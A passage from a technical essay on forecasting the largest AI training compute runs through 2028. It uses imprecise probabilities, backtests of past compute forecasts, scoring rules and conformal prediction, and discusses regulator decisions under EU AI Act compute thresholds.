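To learn, the forecaster can replace each fixed rate with a prior centred on it. If every prior is a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, then $n$ further years shrink the range of central estimates by the factor

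$$\frac{1}{1 + n\tau^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.63$, three more years narrow the range of rates by about a quarter on the logarithmic scale, and ten years narrow it by half. The ratio between the fastest and slowest rates falls from 2.8 to 2.2 after three years and to 1.7 after ten. Most of this narrowing comes too late for a forecast of 2028.

In their work on predictive inference, de Cooman and colleagues say that a theory of learning should allow, but not require, people to start with very imprecise models and become more precise as observations come in. The mixtures with imaginary observations become more precise automatically because $s/(N+s)$ shrinks as $N$ grows, and the choice of $s$ determines how fast.

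Another option is to drop models that fit the past badly. With $\sigma = 0.63$, growth of 2.5x a year makes the 13 past increments about a quarter as probable as 4.85x does, and 6.9x makes them about two-thirds as probable. Dropping only models that make the increments less than a tenth as probable as the best model does would therefore keep the whole range. The range is wide largely because the data only weakly distinguish between these growth rates, so a method that narrowed it quickly would have to rely on something other than these data.

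### Bounds that widen with new evidence

New evidence usually narrows the bounds, but it can also widen them, and sometimes it does so whatever it turns out to be. This effect is called dilation. Suppose the forecaster gives a precise 76% to the record reaching $10^{28}$ FLOP. An anonymous insider then offers to tell her whether it will. She knows only that the insider's chance $r$ of being right, whatever the truth is, lies between 10% and 90%. If the insider says yes, Bayes' rule gives

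$$P(A \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.76\,r}{0.76\,r + 0.24\,(1-r)},$$

which runs from 26% to 97% as $r$ varies. If the insider says no, $r$ and $1-r$ swap places and the range is the same. She knows before asking that either answer will replace 76% with "26% to 97%".

Many critics reject imprecise probability for this reason, because learning something should not leave a person worse informed. Defenders answer that the imprecision already existed, but about a different event. Before the conversation, her probability that the insider would say yes and be right already ranged from 8% to 68%. Each model also behaves normally, since its two possible results average 76% when weighted by how likely each answer is.

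The defence explains why the range is wide but doesn't make the result more useful. For training compute, the practical remedy is to think harder about the source's reliability. A company insider is unlikely to be wrong more often than right. If $r$ is at least 50%, a yes gives a range of 76% to 97% and a no gives 26% to 76%, so she now knows which way to revise her probability after either answer. She could also ignore a source whose reliability she knows nothing about, but then she would no longer be updating every model by Bayes' rule.

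Vague company statements about training compute raise the same problem. If the forecaster can't say how often such statements mislead, she should expect some of them to widen her bounds.

### Exchangeable sets of models

There are two ways to extend exchangeability to a set of models. One asks only that shuffling the years leave the bounds the same. The other, which de Cooman and colleagues adopt from Walley, asks that the forecaster be willing to swap any bet $f$ for the same bet with the years shuffled, $\pi f$:

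$$\underline{P}(\pi f - f) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every bet } f \text{ and every shuffle } \pi.$$

Here $\underline{P}$ of a bet is its lowest expected value over the set. Suppose that in one model growth slows, with an 80% chance of a fast 2026 and a 40% chance of a fast 2028, and that another model reverses the two figures. The probability of a fast year then has bounds of 40% and 80% in both 2026 and 2028. But swapping a \$100 bet on a fast 2026 for one on a fast 2028 would lose \$40 on average under the first model. The forecaster won't make the swap, so the years aren't exchangeable for her, even though their bounds match.

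De Cooman and colleagues state the general rule that the bounds are exchangeable in the stronger sense only if every model in the largest set compatible with them is exchangeable. They also extend de Finetti's theorem. For a fixed number of years, an exchangeable set works like drawing balls from an urn without replacement when the forecaster knows only bounds on the urn's contents. This version doesn't require the years to be part of an infinite sequence.

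A set made only of exchangeable models includes no model in which the order of the years matters, however wide its range of growth rates. For example, every exchangeable model makes the record as likely to grow more in 2026 than in 2028 as the reverse. Ignoring ties, the probability of more growth in 2026 is therefore 50%, whether the growth rate is 2.5x or 6.9x a year. The lower and upper probabilities are both 50% because every model in the set rules out a tendency for growth to slow or speed up. A model in which growth falls by 0.15 orders of magnitude each year would give 63%.

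The same gap appears if the growth process can change from year to year. If the chance of a fast year is between 40% and 80% and is the same in both years, the probability of a fast 2026 followed by a slow 2027 is between 16% and 25%. If the chance can differ between the two years, that probability is between 8% and 48%.

For the $10^{28}$ FLOP question, letting each year have its own growth rate between 2.5x and 6.9x doesn't change the bounds, because the extremes still come from three years at 2.5x or three at 6.9x. A trend towards slower growth does change them if it takes growth below 2.5x. If growth starts at 3.5x a year and falls by 0.15 orders of magnitude every year, as the rule on gradual change allows with $M = 0.15$, the record has only a 30% chance of reaching $10^{28}$ FLOP. A forecaster who thinks such a slowdown is possible needs to add it to the set explicitly, because extending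 the range of constant growth rates from 2.5x down to 2x would reduce the lower bound only to 36%.

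## Test the methods on past forecasts

The best-known growth rate for training compute is the 11.5x a year that OpenAI reported in 2018. A forecast that extended this rate would have been more than a thousand times too high by the end of 2020. A backtest tests a forecasting method by making a forecast with only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. On the record series, forecasts using average growth over all past years do better than those using the last four, but only a handful of tests are possible, and the results depend on which compute estimates are used.

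### Growth of 11.5x a year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its data start with AlexNet, an image classifier that took two graphics chips less than a week to train, and end five years later with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained with 300,000 times as much compute.

OpenAI wrote that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would end soon. The largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so spending on runs had room to grow. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

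The next table extends the trend from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, about $1.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP in October 2017.

| Year-end | Trend of 11.5x a year | Record | Trend divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.1\times10^{26}$ | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 1,300 |
| 2023 | $6.3\times10^{29}$ | $5.0\times10^{25}$ | 13,000 |
| 2025 | $8.4\times10^{31}$ | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | 170,000 |

On current estimates, the fast growth had already stopped after 2016. OpenAI's chart kept rising through 2017 because its figure for AlphaGo Zero was about 250 times the current estimate. Even on OpenAI's figure, the fast growth did not continue, since GPT-3, nearly three years later, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

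### What the critics got right

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. He put the cost of the largest experiment at $10 million and calculated that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company prepared to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government spending $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, would reach its limit in five to six. Much cheaper hardware could stretch the total to ten years. (His formula confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year, which makes the periods 7% to 9% too long.)

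Carey called these upper limits and said the trend could stop sooner, and it stopped far sooner. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that compute for the largest runs had less than doubled in three years, and estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million. That is less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a company could spend, so lack of money can't explain why growth slowed then. A cost ceiling gives the latest date a trend can end, but the likely date may be much earlier.

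Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, they had also overestimated how long its growth could last. An unusually high growth rate is therefore a reason to expect slower growth later.

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeated the cost calculation with newer data. At 3.4 months per doubling, one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out earlier, since by the end of 2025 training one model would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. CSET noted that its chip count could be wrong by a factor of ten without moving this date by more than a year. The date moves so little because the trend is so fast. If compute grew 4x a year, the same error would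 move it by 1.7 years.

CSET concluded that the slowdown "may have already begun", and it was right that growth of 11.5x a year could not last. It also expected future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but the compute record then grew 250-fold in the four years to the end of 2025, or 4x a year. Extending the stall Lyzhov described would also have given a forecast that was far too low. One doubling in the three years after 2020 would have brought the record to $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, 80 times less than it actually reached.

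The critics showed that one growth rate had to end, which is little help in predicting the rate that would follow. The closest number came from a different approach, in which CSET calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least $3.9\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's later estimate for the real GPT-4 is $2\times10^{25}$. The closeness is partly luck, because CSET didn't claim that OpenAI would build such a model.

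### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2024 Epoch AI checked its growth rates of 4x to 5x a year by projecting from GPT-3's $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP in May 2020 to the release dates of the two largest models with compute estimates. The first two growth-rate rows in this table are Epoch's predictions.

| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | $1\times10^{25}$ | $4\times10^{25}$ |
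| 5x | $3\times10^{25}$ | $8\times10^{25}$ |
| 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | $8\times10^{24}$ | $1.8\times10^{25}$ |
| 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) | $7\times10^{25}$ | $2.7\times10^{26}$ |
| Epoch's estimate of actual compute | $2\times10^{25}$ | $5\times10^{25}$ |

Both estimates fall between the predictions at 4x and 5x a year, so these growth rates describe the period well. This doesn't show that anyone could have known the rates in 2020, because Epoch fitted them to data up to May 2024, which include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

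Epoch AI also reports the growth rates estimated from data up to June 2020, which provide a fairer test. Those rates were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. A forecaster who used both as a range would still have bracketed GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the top of the range for Gemini Ultra would have been 15 times the bottom. If she had used only the frontier trend, as is usually advised for forecasting frontier models, her forecast would have been more than five times too high. The slower trend would have been closer, even though it describes the wrong group of models.

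### A backtest on the record series

We can run the same test on the record series from several dates. The table shows three-year forecasts made at the end of 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, first using the average of all yearly increments up to that date, then the average of the last four increments. The last column uses the range of 2.5x to 6.9x a year from the earlier bounds.

| Forecast made at end of | Target year-end | Record | All years | Last four years | 2.5x to 6.9x a year |
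|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2019 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ | $7.1\times10^{24}$ (64x too high) | $7.1\times10^{24}$ (64x too high) | $1.0\times10^{23}$ to $2.2\times10^{24}$ |
| 2018 | 2021 | $2.0\times10^{24}$ | $1.0\times10^{24}$ (1.9x too low) | $1.1\times10^{23}$ (18x too low) | $1.4\times10^{23}$ to $2.9\times10^{24}$ |
| 2020 | 2023 | $5.0\times10^{25}$ | $4.3\times10^{25}$ (1.2x too low) | $5.6\times10^{24}$ (9x too low) | $4.8\times10^{24}$ to $1.0\times10^{26}$ |
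| 2022 | 2025 | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | $2.7\times10^{26}$ (1.9x too low) | $2.0\times10^{26}$ (2.5x too low) | $4.2\times10^{25}$ to $8.9\times10^{26}$ |

In 2016 the series had only four increments, so the two averages are the same, and both miss badly. After that, the average of all years is always within a factor of two, while the four-year average is always too low. In 2018 and 2020 its window contained the quiet years 2017 and 2018 and only one large jump.

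The range contains the record all four times, though only barely in 2019. That result depends heavily on hindsight, because the two ends of the range come from the growth of chip sales since 2024 and the pooled rate up to 2025. At every date, she could instead have used a range with the same proportions, from about half the pooled rate known at the time to 1.4 times that rate. From 2016, this rule gives growth of 5.3x to 14.5x a year, and the 2019 record is a ninth of the value projected at the lower end. The other three records fall within the rule's ranges.

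Four tests of this kind show very little. The forecast periods overlap, and the nine years from 2017 to 2025 hold only three separate three-year stretches. If the two averages were equally good, the average of all years would still be more accurate in all three stretches one time in eight. Even if the four tests were independent, a range that contains the outcome 70% of the time would have a 24% chance of containing all four outcomes, so a perfect result can't confirm that a 90% range contains the outcome 90% of the time.

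Another problem is that these forecasts use today's estimates, and a forecaster at the time would have had different ones. At the end of 2018, the largest estimate available was OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Averaging all years from that figure gives $8.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP for 2021, which is about 40 times too high. With today's estimates, the same method from the same date gives a forecast that is 1.9 times too low.

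The large error in the forecast from 2016 also depends on a doubtful number, the estimate of $6.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP for GNMT, that year's record holder. OpenAI had reached nearly the same figure by calculating the compute for a smaller version and multiplying it by 32, a compromise between 10 and 100, to account for the far larger amount of data used to train the production model. If the right multiplier is 10, the forecast for 2019 would be roughly ten times too high instead of 64 times.

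### Scoring precise forecasts

With more forecasts to compare, a forecaster needs a rule that turns each one into a number. The rule should be strictly proper, which means that she gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes, and only by doing so. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic score has this property. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) credits it to Good in 1952. If she gives the event probability $x$, her penalty is

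$$-\ln x \ \text{ if it happens}, \qquad -\ln(1-x) \ \text{ if it doesn't}.$$

If a forecaster believes there is a 76% chance that the training compute record will reach $10^{28}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, reporting 76% gives her an expected penalty of 0.55 under the logarithmic score. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.63, and retreating to 60% raises it to 0.61. The penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes her average penalty infinite. For a full distribution, the score uses the probability density at the value that occurred.

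When a forecast consists of a range, the interval score is easier to use. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the penalty is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(0,\ l-x,\ x-u).$$

The first term penalizes width, and the second penalizes outcomes outside the range. For a 90% range, $2/\alpha$ is 20. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but removes 20 times as much if the outcome lies above the range. Raising it therefore reduces the expected penalty only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 5%. The same holds for lowering the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

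For example, the earlier regression forecast for 2028 had a 90% range 2.06 orders of magnitude wide, while the range from the average increment was 4.32 wide. If the 2028 record falls within both ranges, the regression scores better. But the average increment scores better if the record falls within its range and misses the regression's by more than a factor of 1.3.

The next table applies this to the backtest. It includes the regression line, whose forecast from 2016 was 79 times too high and whose later forecasts were 3.3, 1.3 and 1.3 times too high. Errors, widths and scores are in orders of magnitude, and the typical error is the root mean square.

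| Method | Typical error | Typical error without 2016 | Records inside 90% range | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all years | 0.93 | 0.23 | 4 of 4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Average of last four years | 1.22 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Regression on all years | 0.99 | 0.32 | 4 of 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The ranges around the two averages contain all four records, but they are so wide that this is not impressive. The range from 2016 spans nine orders of magnitude, and its lower end is below the record that already existed. The regression's ranges are about half as wide and also contain all four records, so this small test favours the assumption that yearly surprises fade.

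Very narrow ranges score worse. The range from half the pooled rate to 1.4 times it is 1.3 orders of magnitude wide, but if she had given it as a 90% range, the miss in 2019 would have raised its average score to 6.0. The range covers different growth rates but leaves out the scatter from year to year, so it was not a 90% range.

### Why a set of models has no such score

In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. For example, a forecaster's probability that the record reaches $10^{28}$ FLOP might run from 46% to 87%. For honesty to be clearly her best policy, reporting that range must have a better expected score than reporting just 46%, under every probability in the range, including 46% itself. But then someone who firmly believes 46% would also have a better expected score if he reported the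 range, so the score would reward him for pretending to be unsure.

She could instead judge each report by its worst expected score. Under the logarithmic score, she would then report 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens. A forecaster whose range was 10% to 90% would also report 50%, so nobody could distinguish the two forecasters by their reports.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, get around this by including the person who will use the forecast. That person has to turn the range into a decision, for example by averaging the models or by preparing for the worst one. A forecaster who knew the rule could tailor her report to it, so the user announces only the probability of using each rule. Singh and colleagues prove that a score that depends on a random draw among the rules can be strictly proper for sets. This solves a problem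 of incentives, but someone testing her own methods on old data has no reason to lie to herself. She still needs a way to judge which set of models did better.

A rough substitute is to check coverage and width together. Probability bounds have good coverage if, over many events, the share that happen lies between the average lower and average upper probability. In the backtest, the record grew at least 20-fold in three of the four periods, or 75%, which is inside the earlier bounds of 46% and 87%. The test can't rule out either bound, because three or more successes in four independent tries would come up 25% of the time if the true chance were 46%, and three or fewer would come up 43% of the time if it were 87%.

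The test must also take into account how wide the intervals are, because bounds of 0% and 100% always contain the outcome. How much extra width to accept for one fewer miss is a judgment that depends on what the forecast is for.

### Evidence from other technologies

There are few past forecasts of training compute, so it makes sense to look at other series that grow or shrink exponentially. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and projected that average up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

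If yearly shocks are independent and accumulate, the squared error after $\tau$ years, with a growth rate estimated from $m$ changes, should rise in proportion to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The average-increment range for 2028 uses this expression with $\tau = 3$ and $m = 13$. The errors in the 53 technologies grew with the horizon in this way, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched the larger errors by assuming that a good year tends to follow a good year.

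They also found that forecasts improved as they used more past years, up to the 16 they could test. Costs had clear structural breaks, but these were not common or large enough to make the older data harmful. This supports pooling, though the benefit should be smaller than the backtest on the record series suggests. With independent shocks, averaging ten increments instead of four should reduce the error of a three-year forecast by only 14%. In the last three tests the error fell by three quarters, and much of that drop was probably luck.

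The evidence conflicts on whether surprises fade. Farmer and Lafond report that letting shocks accumulate gave better forecasts of technology costs than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. In the compute record, however, neighbouring increments are negatively correlated. Part of this difference may come from how the series are built. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes neighbouring changes look more alike, whereas a record tends to alternate between jumps and quiet years. The result for technologies is therefore a reason to distrust the regression's narrow ranges, but not to assume that good years for training compute follow one another.

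The technologies are not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Unit cost is also only one factor in training compute. Much of the past growth in compute came from higher spending, and there is no similar dataset of spending booms for testing forecasts of that factor.

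More elaborate methods have not done much better. A common alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In 2013, Nagy and co-authors tested it against Moore's law, which assumes a steady exponential trend over time. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Getting the same answer from a time trend and a model of chip production is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

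### Guarantees without exchangeability

A forecaster can also use conformal prediction to build a range from the ranks of past errors. In the simplest version, she fits a model on some of the data, collects $n$ absolute errors on the rest, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, she adds the error whose rank is $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, to the new forecast and subtracts it from the same forecast. The range is guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of containing the next outcome if the past errors and the next one are exchangeable.

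With fewer than nine past errors, that rank is larger than $n$ and the 90% range is infinite. With the four errors from the backtest, we can guarantee at most 4/5, or 80%, coverage, and only by using the largest error, the factor of 64 from 2016. Dividing and multiplying the pooled forecast for the end of 2028 by 64 gives a range of $8.9\times10^{26}$ to $3.7\times10^{30}$ FLOP. Even 80% is optimistic, because the forecast periods overlap and the later forecasts used more data.

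Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when the data are not exchangeable. The forecaster gives each past error $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The probability of containing the outcome then falls short of its target by at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of errors would change if error $i$ and the next error swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the swap could always be detected. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is 0, so the full guarantee holds even with the weights.

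Suppose the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the average error in 2016 differed from today's by one standard deviation. Then $d_i$ for that error is at most 0.62. If the other three errors are comparable with the next one, equal weights reduce the guarantee from 80% to 68%. Giving the 2016 error a weight of 0.2 reduces the shortfall, but it also leaves less past data, which lowers the starting level to 76%. The resulting guarantee is 73%.

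Weighting can help much more on long series. When Barber and colleagues tested it on Australian electricity data, the weighted method's coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while the ordinary method's fell far below it for a long stretch. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends giving more weight to recent data.

The forecaster still has to judge which years are alike, because she can't measure $d_i$ from four errors. Barber and colleagues say that anyone who uses the method assumes the weighted sum is small. The forecaster must also set the weights without looking at the errors. She may give 2016 less weight because it is the oldest forecast, or because spare capacity drove growth in the years before it, but not because it missed by a factor of 64.

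## Act when the methods disagree

Suppose a regulator can pay a cost $c$ now to be ready for training runs of $10^{28}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. If it doesn't pay and such a run happens by then, it suffers a loss $L$. With a single probability $p$ of such a run, waiting costs $pL$ on average, so the regulator should prepare if

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

The pooled trend gives 76%, but growth rates from 2.5x to 6.9x a year give anything from 46% to 87%. Whether that disagreement matters depends on the cost. Let the loss be €100 million, so that waiting costs between €46 million and €87 million on average:

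- If preparing costs €30 million, it is cheaper than waiting under every model.
- If it costs €90 million, waiting is cheaper under every model.
- If it costs €60 million, preparing is cheaper only if compute grows faster than about 3.4x a year.

More work on the forecast can help only in the third case. Even there, the loss may be harder to estimate than the probability. If the regulator knows only that the loss is between €70 million and €200 million, then $c/L$ could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.86. That interval covers nearly the whole range in which the models disagree and part of the range in which they agree.

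### Rules for the middle range

One option, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, is to choose the action with the best expected value under its least favourable model. If preparing costs a fixed €60 million, the regulator prepares, because waiting costs up to €87 million.

Minimax regret instead compares each choice with the best choice under the same model. If the true probability is 46%, preparing costs €14 million more than waiting would have. If it is 87%, waiting costs €27 million more than preparing would have. The regulator picks the smaller of these worst regrets and prepares. In general it prepares if

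$$c - 0.46L < 0.87L - c, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{c}{L} < 0.665.$$

The other two rules only remove bad options. E-admissibility keeps an option if it is best under at least one model. Maximality keeps an option unless one alternative beats it under every model. At €60 million, both rules keep preparing and waiting as options.

| Cost of preparing | Pooled trend (76%) | Worst-case expected value | Minimax regret | E-admissibility and maximality |
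|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 million | prepare | prepare | prepare | prepare |
| €60 million | prepare | prepare | prepare | either |
| €75 million | prepare | prepare | wait | either |
| €90 million | wait | wait | wait | wait |

If the set contains only one probability, the decision rules agree. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility then all amount to maximising expected value.

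E-admissibility and maximality always agree with two options but can differ with three. Suppose the regulator could also prepare partially, for €40 million, and would then lose only €35 million if the run happened. The expected cost of partial preparation, in millions of euros, is $40 + 35p$, compared with 60 for full preparation and $100p$ for waiting. Partial preparation is never the cheapest option, since waiting is cheaper when $p$ is below 62% and full preparation is cheaper when $p$ is above 57%. E-admissibility therefore excludes it, but maximality allows it because neither alternative is cheaper across the whole range.

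Under minimax regret, the regulator would choose partial preparation, because its worst regret, €10.5 million, is the lowest. But if the regulator drew lots, with a 65% chance of preparing fully and a 35% chance of waiting, its expected cost would be $39 + 35p$, which is €1 million less than partial preparation under every model. Comparing options in pairs doesn't reveal this advantage. In practice, a public body can't easily justify drawing lots, so it may still prefer partial preparation.

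The worst-case rule can also choose an option that no model ranks first. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. E-admissibility excludes that bet and keeps three others, while maximality keeps all four.

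### Too cautious or too undecided

The objection to worst-case reasoning is that it lets one model determine the decision. In this example the decision depends only on the upper probability, which depends on the fastest growth rate in the set and the assumed scatter. With less scatter, the upper probability rises from 87% to 96%, and the regulator would then pay even €90 million. If it knew nothing about the probability, it would pay €99 million to avoid a possible loss of €100 million.

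E-admissibility and maximality have the opposite problem, because they let the regulator choose either option at any cost from €46 million to €87 million, which is most of the range where it needed advice. More evidence helps, though. Troffaes notes that the list of acceptable options can only shrink when the set of models does.

Indecision can also mean missing a sure gain when choices come one after another. Bradley describes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone with no idea of the bias may refuse each bet, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, but he later acknowledged that one does. Others reply that a rule can reasonably permit refusing both. The practical lesson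 for a regulator is to evaluate related measures together, since two programmes that each look doubtful may be clearly worthwhile as a pair.

Defenders of sets answer that reporting a single number hides the disagreement without resolving it. A regulator would prepare at €75 million given the pooled 76%, but would wait given the 68% from averaging over the range of growth rates. A regulator who receives only one of these figures won't know that the decision depended on the forecaster's choice of method.

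An average of forecasts can imply something that none of the forecasters believes. Suppose two advisers agree that two laboratories' chances of reaching $10^{28}$ FLOP are independent, but one puts each chance at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Averaging their forecasts gives each laboratory a 50% chance and both a 28% chance of succeeding, instead of the 25% that independence would imply. Under the averaged forecast, one laboratory's success is evidence that the other will succeed, which both advisers reject. The arithmetic comes from a more general example by Bradley.

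Bradley also describes a planner who hears that sea level will rise moderately "on average" and builds flood defences that can't be extended. With the full range, the planner would have known to allow for a large rise. But Bradley concedes that a range can be too wide to help, as when climate scenarios run from an ice age to fatal heat.

The regulator still has to act, and whatever it does will imply some probability. If it pays €60 million, it acts as though the chance were at least 60%. Paying doesn't make the forecast more precise, so the regulator has relied on some other reason, such as a preference for avoiding large losses, and it should say so.

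The regulator can sometimes postpone the decision. If preparation takes less than two years, it could first see what developers publish about their 2026 training runs. A published estimate of $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP would raise the bounds to 71% and 94%, and preparing at a cost of €60 million would then be right under every model. A year without a new record would lower the bounds to 29% and 66%. Not preparing would then be right under every model if preparation cost €75 million, but at €60 million the right choice would still depend on the model.

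### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators already use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as a potential systemic risk. Its developer must assess risks, test for dangerous capabilities, secure the model and report serious incidents, as the trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. Developers of smaller general-purpose models, from $10^{23}$ FLOP, have lighter duties such as documentation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover.

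The number of staff this takes depends on how many models cross the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected total AI compute and assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in recent years. They expect 165 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. They expect 81 above $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, with an interval from 45 to 148.

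Their growth rate of 4.1x a year is a weighted average of two figures. Total training compute grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast of computing supply and its use gave 3.4x. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first and called the weighting subjective. The table shows their median counts for the end of 2028 under other weightings.

| Growth in total AI compute | Above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | Above $10^{27}$ | Above $10^{28}$ |
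|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x a year | 150 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 4.1x a year | 165 | 81 | 27 | 3 |
| 4.4x a year | 178 | 87 | 30 | 4 |
| 4.85x a year | 195 | 101 | 41 | 8 |

(The caption for the slowest case seems to swap the two weights, since giving more weight to 6.3x growth could not lower the counts.)

Going from the slowest to the fastest growth raises the count of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by 30% and the count above $10^{27}$ by a factor of 2.7. At $10^{28}$ it changes the answer to the regulator's question, because at least one such model by the end of 2028 is more likely than not at 4.1x growth but not at 3.7x.

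So a regulator can be confident about one decision and not about another. An office able to handle only 80 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP would probably be too small by the end of 2028 at every growth rate in the table, since the lowest 90% interval starts at 88. It is still unclear whether the office should prepare for models trained with $10^{28}$ FLOP. The number of models the law covers may differ from the forecast, because some models will never reach the European market and the law may also cover companies that modify existing models.

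Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median of 235 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The first model above $10^{28}$ FLOP appears in 2029 in the conservative scenario, 2028 in the median and 2027 in the aggressive. By 2030 the largest runs will be far above $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the number of models above that level depends less on spending than on how many models developers train and how they divide compute among them.

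### Short histories behind the counts

The two forecasts handle the lack of data differently. Kumar and Manning use only data from 2017 to 2023. They leave out earlier years because those predate the Transformer, and 2024 because the database was still incomplete. That leaves 296 models, but often only six yearly values for estimating how a parameter varies. They compensate with wide ranges. For example, the largest model's share of each year's training compute was between 10% and 46%, apart from one outlier of 78%, and they allow 5% to 50% in their forecast.

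Their 90% intervals contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023. They consider this strong support, but they chose the model's parameters using those same years, so it isn't a real backtest.

Epoch AI uses data from 2010 to 2024 and backtests a simplified version of its model. Its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 models per threshold with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019.

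Even with the longer history, the choice of period still matters. For the number of notable models released each year, a straight line fits 2010–2024 better than exponential growth, by 12 points on the Bayesian information criterion. With 2000–2009 added, exponential growth fits better by 12 points. By 2030, the straight line gives 68 new models a year and the exponential gives 162. Epoch used the straight line in its conservative scenario and the exponential in its median one, which is a reasonable way to keep both projections instead of choosing one based on the start date.

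A regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting a relative threshold. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. The number stays stable because the threshold rises with the largest run. But the regulator would need to know the size of that run, which developers often don't disclose. A relative rule would also stop covering older models as the largest run grew, even if they were as dangerous as before.

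### When slower compute delays capabilities

Regulators usually care about compute because of what it lets AI systems do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how a compute slowdown would affect the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. A 50% time horizon of one hour means an AI system completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

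In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. A slowdown in compute therefore slows both, and the growth rates are proportional:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}.$$

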